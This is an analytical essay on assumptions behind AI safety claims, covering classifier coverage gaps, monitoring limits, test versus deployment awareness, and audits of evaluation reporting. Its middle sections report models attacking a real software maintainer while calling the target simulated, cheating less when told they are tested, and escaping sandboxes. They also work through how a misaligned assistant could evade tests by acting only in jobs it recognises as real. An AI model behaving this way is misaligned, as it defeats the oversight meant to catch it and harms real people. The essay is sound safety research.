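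The ratings for automated research and new weapons are based on claims that the model lacks the necessary capabilities, so they should hold even if every filter fails. The rating for known weapons would not hold, because Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. That rating depends on classifiers, the filters that check exchanges as they happen and block dangerous ones.

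Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Some are about the model itself, such as the claim that it is unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about what happens if the model is misaligned anyway, the third factor in the formula by Balesni and colleagues. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" in most cases where staff use the model, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated where outsiders use it. It also gives the weaker rating to undetected misalignment that is present in all contexts.

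Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from very low to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the hacking-test incidents.

Anthropic's internal monitoring has never covered everything. In February, the company listed automated checks of staff's use of Claude Code, checks of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and whatever staff noticed while working. The automated checks were "offline", meaning they read transcripts afterwards and couldn't stop an action in progress. In another risk assessment, Anthropic said it hoped to improve this coverage. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents by August 31.

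### Eleven months with the filters off

Anthropic first released models with the weapons classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 a day. The total includes every exchange the classifiers missed, whether or not it involved weapons.

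The February report came out during this period, so its statement about classifiers was false for one group of users, but Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the gap. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that the company retroactively revised its rating for known weapons once it did.

Anthropic had tested these classifiers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways around them. But a bounty can't reveal traffic that never reaches the classifier. If a classifier covers a share c of the traffic and blocks a share b of the dangerous requests it reads, the share that gets through is

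1 − c × b

If a safeguard covers 95% of traffic and blocks 99% of the dangerous requests in it, about 6% of all dangerous requests get through. Raising the block rate to 99.9% lowers this only to about 5%, while covering all the traffic lowers it to 1%. These figures assume that dangerous requests are as common in the uncovered traffic as elsewhere, but an attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through it.

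A developer can check coverage by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers processed. This requires only access to the two sets of logs, not a theory of how models work.

The August report describes a second lapse, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists as "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". For a claim about sabotage, this kind of gap matters more than the contractors' chats, because the agents are the potential saboteurs.

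Outside reviewers would have struggled to find such gaps. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers with this access can find flaws in the argument but can't check whether a monitor was on. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

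### What a running monitor can miss

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also miss harmful behaviour that the reasoning wrongly excuses. Anthropic warned that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because the model's reasoning presented its targets as simulated. AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeat this warning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

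In December 2026, AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A claim that relies on monitoring may therefore require retesting the monitor on each new model, even if coverage stays complete.

### Recognising a test and recognising real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Deployment Awareness* defines the counterpart, deployment awareness, as a model's recognition that it is in real use. A model can have either one without the other.

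Suppose a misaligned model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in the rest. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave about ten times and be caught. Now suppose it recognises no tests, but in 1% of real conversations it sees something that no tester could fake. If it misbehaves only in those conversations, it will pass every test. Hubinger's example of a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving is an extreme case.

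More realistic tests help with evaluation awareness, but they help with deployment awareness only if they also include the signs that convince the model it is in real use.

A model doesn't need to plan any of this. Some weeds evolved to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that didn't. Similarly, if developers discard or retrain every model they catch misbehaving, they may end up with a model that misbehaves only where they can't catch it.

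### The best strategy for a misaligned model

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use game theory to work out what tests can reveal about such a model. In their example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and releases it only if it never plants a security flaw. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

If a misaligned assistant planted flaws in a fixed 1% of jobs, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, so a pass would be strong evidence of safety. But a strategic assistant can choose its rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real jobs, and gets one point for each flaw it plants after release and nothing for anything else. If it plants a flaw in each job with probability p, its expected score is

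(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p

The first part is its chance of passing, and the second is the number of flaws it plants if it does.

| Chance of a flaw in each job | Chance of passing | Flaws after release | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |

The best choice is about 1 in 1,000. Testing works fairly well here, because the company catches the assistant 63% of the time and otherwise ends up with about ten flaws instead of thousands.

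If the assistant can recognise 1% of real jobs as real, it can plant flaws in those and write secure code in all other jobs. It is then certain to pass the tests, and its 100 flaws earn 100 points instead of 3.7. Adding tests would not change this score. In this model, waiting for jobs it recognises as real is the assistant's best strategy whenever it expects to recognise more than about one real job in 1,000. With a million tests, the threshold falls to about one in a million, so extra testing makes waiting more attractive.

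The company is better off in the reverse case, where the assistant often recognises tests but rarely recognises real jobs. The assistant's best opportunity to misbehave is then a job without any signs of a test. Such a job may be a test that it failed to recognise, so running more tests raises the chance of catching the assistant.

Kovařík and colleagues call these models basic illustrations. The models show that passing 1,000 tests supports a claim about an AI system's propensities only with a further assumption about what the system can recognise. They don't show that any existing AI system has such goals, and they assume that the company notices every flaw and that an aligned assistant never makes one by accident.

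The example also leaves out monitoring after release. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of catching each flaw, and the company withdraws the assistant the first time it catches one. The assistant would then plant about five flaws on average instead of 100. But if the assistant could also recognise unmonitored work, it could plant flaws only there, and a gap like the one in Anthropic's classifiers would give it many opportunities.

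### What happened when AISI replayed its incident

In the July incident at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had known the project's maintainer was a real person.

They summarized the record of the run up to the moment before the attack, as agents routinely do during long tasks. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Finally, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

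With about four facts about the target added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked just as often as before. Even with all 16 facts added, it attacked in every run. Also adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

Three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The mismatch between answers and actions supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models.

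Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

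### Why newer models attacked less

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined why it did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
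| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so its score is weak evidence that it would behave well if attacking were easier.

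Anthropic's models improved a great deal after Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The AISI researchers therefore can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about the cause, with Anthropic pointing to training and AISI to awareness of the test.

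A model that suspects its environment is fake may still behave badly. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it still attacked in almost a third. A model has less reason to hold back if it believes the victim is fake, but more if it believes someone is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 was wrong when it made that claim in July, and some models write the same thing in ordinary use.

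A direct way to separate the effects of training from those of test awareness is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. One line added to the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

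Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1, so its small change is weak evidence for Anthropic's explanation, at least for that model. If telling the model about a test barely affects whether it cheats, suspicion may not explain why it rarely attacked. But cheating on a task differs from attacking a stranger, and peralice tried the line in only one environment, after a couple of days' work. The Fable 5.2 result is a good reason to repeat the experiment on every new model.

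In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

Without that estimate, the 43% is hard to use. Suppose auditors see misbehaviour in 1% of all transcripts, and awareness suppresses it completely in the 43%. If the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike, the rate without awareness is 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%, which is a modest correction. But if the model mostly notices the tests with the highest stakes, auditors could miss nearly all of its worst behaviour.

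### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing more convincing scenarios. In a production evaluation, which OpenAI has tried, a new model writes the next reply in past conversations with users. Testers don't have to invent a user, so there are fewer signs of a test for the model to detect. The conversations also contain many of the details that might lead a model to conclude it is in real use, which makes this one of the few tests that address deployment awareness.

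Testing a model on past conversations covers only signs that have already appeared. If a model changes its behavior only when it sees next year's news, last month's conversations won't reveal the change. A model with web access can also detect that a conversation is old if today's date is months later than the user's messages imply. A developer would still need millions of conversations to find a one-in-a-million failure.

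Agents are harder to test this way because a new model may take an action that the old one never took, and someone then has to invent the result. AISI's replays started from a real run but had to simulate the tools, using information from the original records. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that the researchers left that model out of the results.

### Comparing behaviour in tests and in use

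To find out whether test behaviour carries over to real use, a developer could start with a fairly common kind of misbehaviour, such as working around a permission check. Anthropic already counts cases of this when it monitors its staff's use. Before each release, the developer would publish a forecast of the real rate based on its tests, then compare it with the rate in the first month of use. If the forecasts for ten models were usually within a factor of two, the tests would be a good basis for claims about this behaviour. If real rates were consistently five times higher than forecast, the developer could multiply its forecasts by five. If the real rate matched the forecast for one model and was 50 times higher for the next, no correction would work.

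The real rate depends on the monitor, which may miss more in messy real work than in tests. So people would need to read a random sample of real transcripts, including ones the monitor passed and ones from parts of the company it doesn't cover.

Severe misbehaviour is too rare to count this way. Researchers could instead train models to misbehave only after seeing a particular sign that they are in real use, then give them to a testing team that doesn't know the sign. If the team's usual tests caught only one in twenty of these models, finding no misbehaviour in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that no such sign would trigger it.

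## How often assumptions go undocumented

Most published evaluations leave out some of the conditions a reader needs to know to apply the result elsewhere. Developers usually describe what they tested and how they scored it, but less often describe how hard the testers tried, what access they had, or which later change would make the result out of date.

Several groups of researchers have counted these omissions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on frontier models by developers and outside testers, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM checklist to three model reports. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) scored the papers that introduced some well-known benchmarks, and *Evaluation Cards* covers a large database of published scores. *Evaluating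 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored companies' safety policies for SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk.

| Audit | Sample | Scoring rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 reports, 2023 to 2025 | 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine topics | 12 reports stated assumptions and 18 stated limitations; access and resources averaged 0.35 |
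| *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* | 3 model reports, spring 2025 | Met, partly met or not met, on 23 criteria | No report had full elicitation details or concrete results that would have changed the conclusion |
| Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | 12 benchmark papers | 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of five fields, then averaged | 0.38 for eight agent benchmarks and 0.66 for four older ones |
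| *Evaluation Cards* | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | Software flags missing settings | 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frontier safety frameworks | 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria | Ten scored 10% or less on stating the assumptions behind loss-of-control measures |

### Model reports

Staufer and colleagues gave a 1 to all 12 reports that stated assumptions, but gave eight reports a 2 for limitations. A developer can admit a limitation without telling readers what its conclusion depends on. For example, it might write that it tested a model for only two days, but not that it assumes attackers with more time couldn't get much more out of the model. If that assumption is false, the conclusion fails.

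Staufer and colleagues also defined assumptions broadly, to include the link between a test and real outcomes, what counts as good performance, and the threat model. A developer could score a 1 by describing an attacker without mentioning tools or scaffolds, so probably fewer than 12 in 20 reports state assumptions about the environment.

Only seven reports gave any information on the testers' access and resources, such as whether they could switch off the safeguards and how much time and computing power they had. No report listed changes that would make its findings obsolete, such as further fine-tuning or a new component in the product.

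The STREAM comparison covered OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Even so, the best-documented test in each report at least partly met only 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. STREAM has 28 criteria, but the total here is 23 because some are alternatives to each other.

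Two of the omissions made results harder for readers to interpret. Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions about bioweapons but didn't publish an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level with them on the other three. One of those comparisons is the flawed virology one, but the others also suggest that Gemini is much more capable than readers would have inferred from the report.

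Some companies disclose far less than these three. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, compared what eight companies had published about tests in four areas of severe risk. It listed some details of the test environment or elicitation for four companies' tests of hacking, three companies' tests of automated AI research, and two companies' tests related to biological and chemical weapons. For scheming, it listed such details only for Google DeepMind, which had published them in a separate research paper. It found no mention of tests in any of the four areas for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The comparison has no scores, so a company counts whether it wrote one line about its scaffold or two pages.

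### Benchmark papers and leaderboards

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their audit after finding two reports whose scores for the same model on the same software engineering benchmark differed by about ten points. The testers had used different scaffolds, one of which had since changed. After an afternoon of reading, the two researchers still couldn't decide which score to cite.

They scored each paper on five fields: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a score came from a single attempt or was the best of a thousand.

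None of the eight fully identified the software environment either. Several gave a label for it, but the label's owner can later attach it to different software, so someone who follows the same instructions a year from now may unknowingly run the test in a different environment. The auditors wanted a digest, which is a code calculated from the environment's contents that changes if any of them change.

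The scaffold field doesn't apply to older benchmarks of fixed questions, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of fields. By Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, this field raises the agent average, although they think it does the opposite. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on it, and leaving it out would lower their overall average from 0.38 to about 0.36. The cost field explains more of the gap, since the older papers averaged 0.50 on it and the agent papers averaged zero.

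These scores are for the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not for later reports that use them. The SWE-bench paper, for example, scored only 0.20, partly because it tested models without an agent scaffold and so had none to describe. A developer that reports a SWE-bench score today might document its scaffold well.

*Evaluation Cards* covers later results and applies a low standard. For an ordinary benchmark, the software checks for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations and maximum length for 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the software also checks for the scaffold and for the evaluation's plan and limits, and the plan and limits were missing every time.

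Developers documented fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had published results, the third parties' records included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' records included none.

Part of this difference may come from how the database collects results, which it gets from testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. Testing software can record the settings automatically, but someone has to copy them out of a developer's PDF, so an entry could be blank even if the developer printed the temperature in its model report. The 0% is therefore good evidence that these settings are hard to find in a usable form, but weaker evidence that developers never publish them.

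The missing settings matter most when scores disagree. More than one organisation had reported the same measurement in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold. But for 98.2% of all pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Few companies use their frameworks to commit to stating their assumptions for every model. Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies had explained what must be true for their measures against loss of control to work. These measures are the evidence a company would need that a highly capable model won't act against its developers' wishes.

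Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. It acknowledged that such measures depend on assumptions, for instance about the model's propensities, but didn't list them for each measure. Meta scored 25% for recognising that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable. The other ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 10% or 0%.

Companies did better on elicitation. One criterion is whether a company has justified the assumption that its testers try as hard as likely attackers would. OpenAI scored 90%, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, but xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored 0%. The largest developers have evidently thought about this assumption, at least for misuse.

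Few frameworks deal with assumptions that become false later. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on explaining how they allow for improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds. Ten scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the company, such as more skilled attackers or easier elicitation.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

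### Why developers leave details out

Testers may have considered something that their report omits. OpenAI, for example, sets "indicative thresholds" internally for results that would suggest a dangerous capability, so it may have had concrete conditions for changing the o3 report's conclusion even though the report gave none. Anthropic published a threshold for each test of Claude Opus 4, but not how the results would combine to change its conclusion.

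A complete report also doesn't show that the test ran as described. If Anthropic had repeated in a model report the claim in its prompts that the test machines were offline, an auditor who read only the report would have given it credit. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the 12 papers they reviewed, but they didn't rerun any of the tests.

When a report omits a detail, outsiders can't check it. A better template could fix this if developers overlooked the detail, but not if they are keeping it secret.

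At least one of the three developers fully met eight of the 23 STREAM criteria and partly met another eight. Google DeepMind gave the range of uncertainty for its virology score but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but not the range. If one company can publish a detail like this, secrecy is unlikely to be why the others omitted it. Safety frameworks show the same pattern. Their median score is 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

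No developer even partly met the other seven STREAM criteria, which is harder to explain. One requires a detailed description of elicitation, which might help attackers or competitors. Another requires an example question, which could reveal dangerous information, although a developer can black out the sensitive words, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

Lack of time also plays a part. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, and one who develops evaluations said that reports often lack details about the evaluators because the writers are short of time or think the technical details are enough. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that testing software save the settings after every run, and they wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two existing scaffolds to show how. Recording temperature, tools and step limits this way would take almost no effort. It wouldn't help with a claim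 about who will use the model, because the software has no record of that.

A template and some software could therefore fill many of the gaps. Elicitation is more likely to need an auditor as well.

### Has disclosure improved?

The five audits don't establish how often assumptions go undocumented, because each used its own sample and scoring rule. Only *Audit Cards* covers several years, and it shows no trend. Six of the ten earliest reports in it stated assumptions, as did six of the ten latest, the last of which dates from February 2025.

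Two newer audits include documents from 2026. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, had two outside coders check system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports for several disclosures. Only 13% of the documents reported an elicitation budget. The share was below 25% in every group of documents, so the benchmark papers alone don't explain the low figure.

But their coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the median across questions was 0.21. When one coder repeated the work, agreement with the first attempt was 0.84. The two coders mostly disagreed about whether a question applied to a document, rather than about what the document said. The 13% is therefore a rough figure. The same caution applies to audits with a single scorer, such as the one of 12 benchmark papers, because a second person might have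 scored several entries differently.

Academic papers also often leave out details of how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Of the papers available in full text, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. The date matters because companies can update a model without changing its name. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on.

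Readers often see only the abstract, so they can easily miss these conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor might read that AI can't diagnose a disease when the researchers tested one small, older model with reasoning off and no web search. The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, and this gap has been growing.

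Leading developers show some signs of progress. The researchers who applied STREAM had the impression that model reports have become more detailed. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 notes which version of the model each test used, and METR now publishes the assumptions behind some of its conclusions. However, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies' openness about their models, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two editions, according to figures Gringras and Salahshoor cite. The index covers much more than test conditions, so the fall doesn't show that companies now describe their tests less well.

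The best model reports have probably improved, but these audits don't show that the typical report has. To find out, two coders could apply one scoring rule to the same companies' reports from 2024, 2025 and 2026. They would first need to agree on which questions apply to which reports, because that is what the coders for Angulo and colleagues disagreed about.

### Which of the five assumptions the audits count

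| Assumption | What the audits counted |
|---|---|
| Tool access | Only as part of a combined score with the scaffold: seven of eight agent benchmark papers described these partly and none fully |
| Scaffold | The same combined score |
| Elicitation | Full details in none of three model reports; budgets in 13% of a mixed set of documents; a score of 0% for five of 12 frameworks on matching attackers' effort |
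| User population | Nothing on ordinary users |
| Monitoring and safeguards | Safeguards during tests, in three model reports; nothing on whether monitoring covers everyone who uses the product |

Elicitation is the only one of the five that several audits have counted separately. A reader can't tell from a low combined score for tools and scaffold which of them is missing. A benchmark paper that lists every tool can still score 0.5 because it doesn't identify the software environment.

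Attackers have had more attention than other users, for example in James Zhang's study of how companies' policies describe attackers. None of these audits counts how often developers state which ordinary users a result applies to. The medical trial suggests that this omission could be serious.

The audits also don't record whether developers state how much of their traffic the safeguards and monitoring cover. STREAM's criterion on safeguards concerns which ones were active in the test, so a report could have met it even while Anthropic's weapons classifiers were missing its contractors' exchanges.

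Auditors could count both using public documents. For each claim in a model report that a product is safe to use, they would record whether the developer named the users it had in mind, gave the share of traffic that its safeguards cover, and explained how it measured that share. A developer that had never compared its logs could not provide that explanation.

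## Would an assumption register improve safety frameworks?

A developer with an assumption register would have to compare those logs on a schedule. Each entry states one assumption behind a safety claim, the evidence for the assumption, who is responsible for it, how to check it and when it expires. None of the main safety frameworks or laws requires a register, but several require parts of one.

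### What frameworks and laws require now

The main company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1 since April). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such policies as a foundation for regulation, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. To help show that they comply with the AI Act, developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which has a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues.

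| Text | Assumptions and test conditions | When the developer must look again |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | No separate item for either; Risk Reports cover threat models, evidence, safeguards and anything else material | Every three to six months, and when a new model is significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The scope of testing, in public; "notable limitations", in an internal report on safeguards | When new features, fine-tuning access or released weights make an earlier report inapplicable |
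| Google's framework | No separate item for either | When a new version's abilities could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
| EU code | Assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems; how testers elicited its abilities | After serious incidents or near misses, or when safeguards weaken or the model changes |
| SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | At least once a year, and under criteria the developer sets itself |

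The EU code is the only one of these texts that explicitly calls for assumptions about the environment. Signatories include them in a model report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they give this report to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The public may never see the assumptions. The code also suggests retesting when a model gets more computing power for its answers or new "affordances", such as tools. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's rules for these models are binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing those rules on August 2, 2026.

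New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). Under this framework, OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are close to a list of assumptions. For example, if a much better scaffold would undo the justification, then the justification depends on the assumption that nobody has one. But the framework doesn't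 commit OpenAI to publishing the conditions, giving each one an owner or checking them on a schedule.

In a passage about insider threats, the same framework states that OpenAI runs models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing network traffic. By May 26, two days before OpenAI published this, models in training had got onto the internet. The statement may still have described the design accurately, but it included no test result or date, so readers couldn't tell whether the restriction was working.

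Anthropic's policy comes close to a register for safeguards. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. But it can report only the deviations it notices, and it took eleven months to notice that its weapons classifiers were missing its contractors' exchanges. Anthropic has also kept an internal record of one kind of assumption. In its lessons from 2024, Anthropic (2026) reports that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, and that it had started to track these gaps systematically.

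These reports can also become outdated between editions. A Risk Report may describe the company as it was 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. An assumption could therefore be seven months old before Anthropic reviews it. For comparison, AISI estimated in February that the time horizon for hacking tasks doubles every 4.7 months.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and sets a minimum result. That covers most of a register entry, but the framework's main text sets no schedule for repeating the measurements. The framework also includes a possible argument that a misaligned model can't do harm because the system gives it no channel through which to act. This is an assumption about the environment, and OpenAI's models disproved a version of it in July.

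Google's trigger depends on a new version of the model, so it would not be set off if outsiders wrote a better scaffold for the old version. Google would have to learn about the scaffold from its monitoring after release, which can lead it to update a safety case.

### How Ariane 5 outgrew its software

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch, destroying the four research satellites on board. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions explained why in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure* (1996):

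1. The unit that measured the rocket's position and motion used software from the older Ariane 4.
2. One routine in it aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it continued for a while after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It had no purpose during Ariane 5's flight, but it still ran.
3. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number became too large.
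4. The error shut down the backup unit and, a fraction of a second later, the main one, which ran the same software. The flight computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, reasoning that those three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin. This was true of the variable that failed when it was used on Ariane 4.

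The board found no justification for that decision in the source code, and the amount of project paperwork obscured the assumption from outside reviewers. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the software against that trajectory. When investigators simulated the flight with the real trajectory, the unit failed in the same way.

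Writing the assumption down was therefore not enough, because someone also had to find it and test it again when the rocket changed. The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, then check each one against the restrictions on the equipment's use.

AI developers can make a similar mistake with an evaluation result. For example, a developer might test a model as a chatbot, then cite the result when deploying the same model in an agent that runs for a week.

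### How other industries keep track of assumptions

A supplier often designs a chip before knowing which car will use it. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, calls such a chip a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the car, for example that another component will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. The car maker then checks each assumption against its own design. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the chip, or show that the mismatch is harmless.

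Like the chip supplier, a company that sells access to an AI model doesn't know what scaffolds, tools and users its customers will have. The car industry's division of work would suit it well, because the developer knows what its tests assumed and the customer knows the product. But a chip has fixed connections and stays the same after delivery, while a model accepts any text and its developer may update it without changing its name. The customer would therefore have to compare the assumptions with its product much more often than a car maker does.

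Military planners have a method for assumptions about the future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues at RAND described it in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), which they developed for the US Army. Planners first look for assumptions that are both important, so that the plan would have to change if they were false, and vulnerable, so that a plausible event could make them false. For each one they choose:

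- a signpost, which is an event that would show the assumption is failing
- a shaping action, which makes it less likely to fail
- a hedging action, which prepares for the case where it fails anyway

Suppose a developer assumes that criminals can't afford more than 50 million tokens per attack. A halving of token prices would be a signpost. Stopping anonymous customers from buying tokens in bulk would be a shaping action, and keeping a stricter filter ready to switch on would be a hedging action. A register entry with only a check and an expiry date would include the signpost but neither of the actions.

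Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adapted this method in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators* (2015). Many companies track general warning signs, such as the number of minor injuries. Leveson argued that they should instead derive warning signs from the assumptions their own system's safety depends on, because accidents often happen when an assumption was wrong from the start or has stopped being true.

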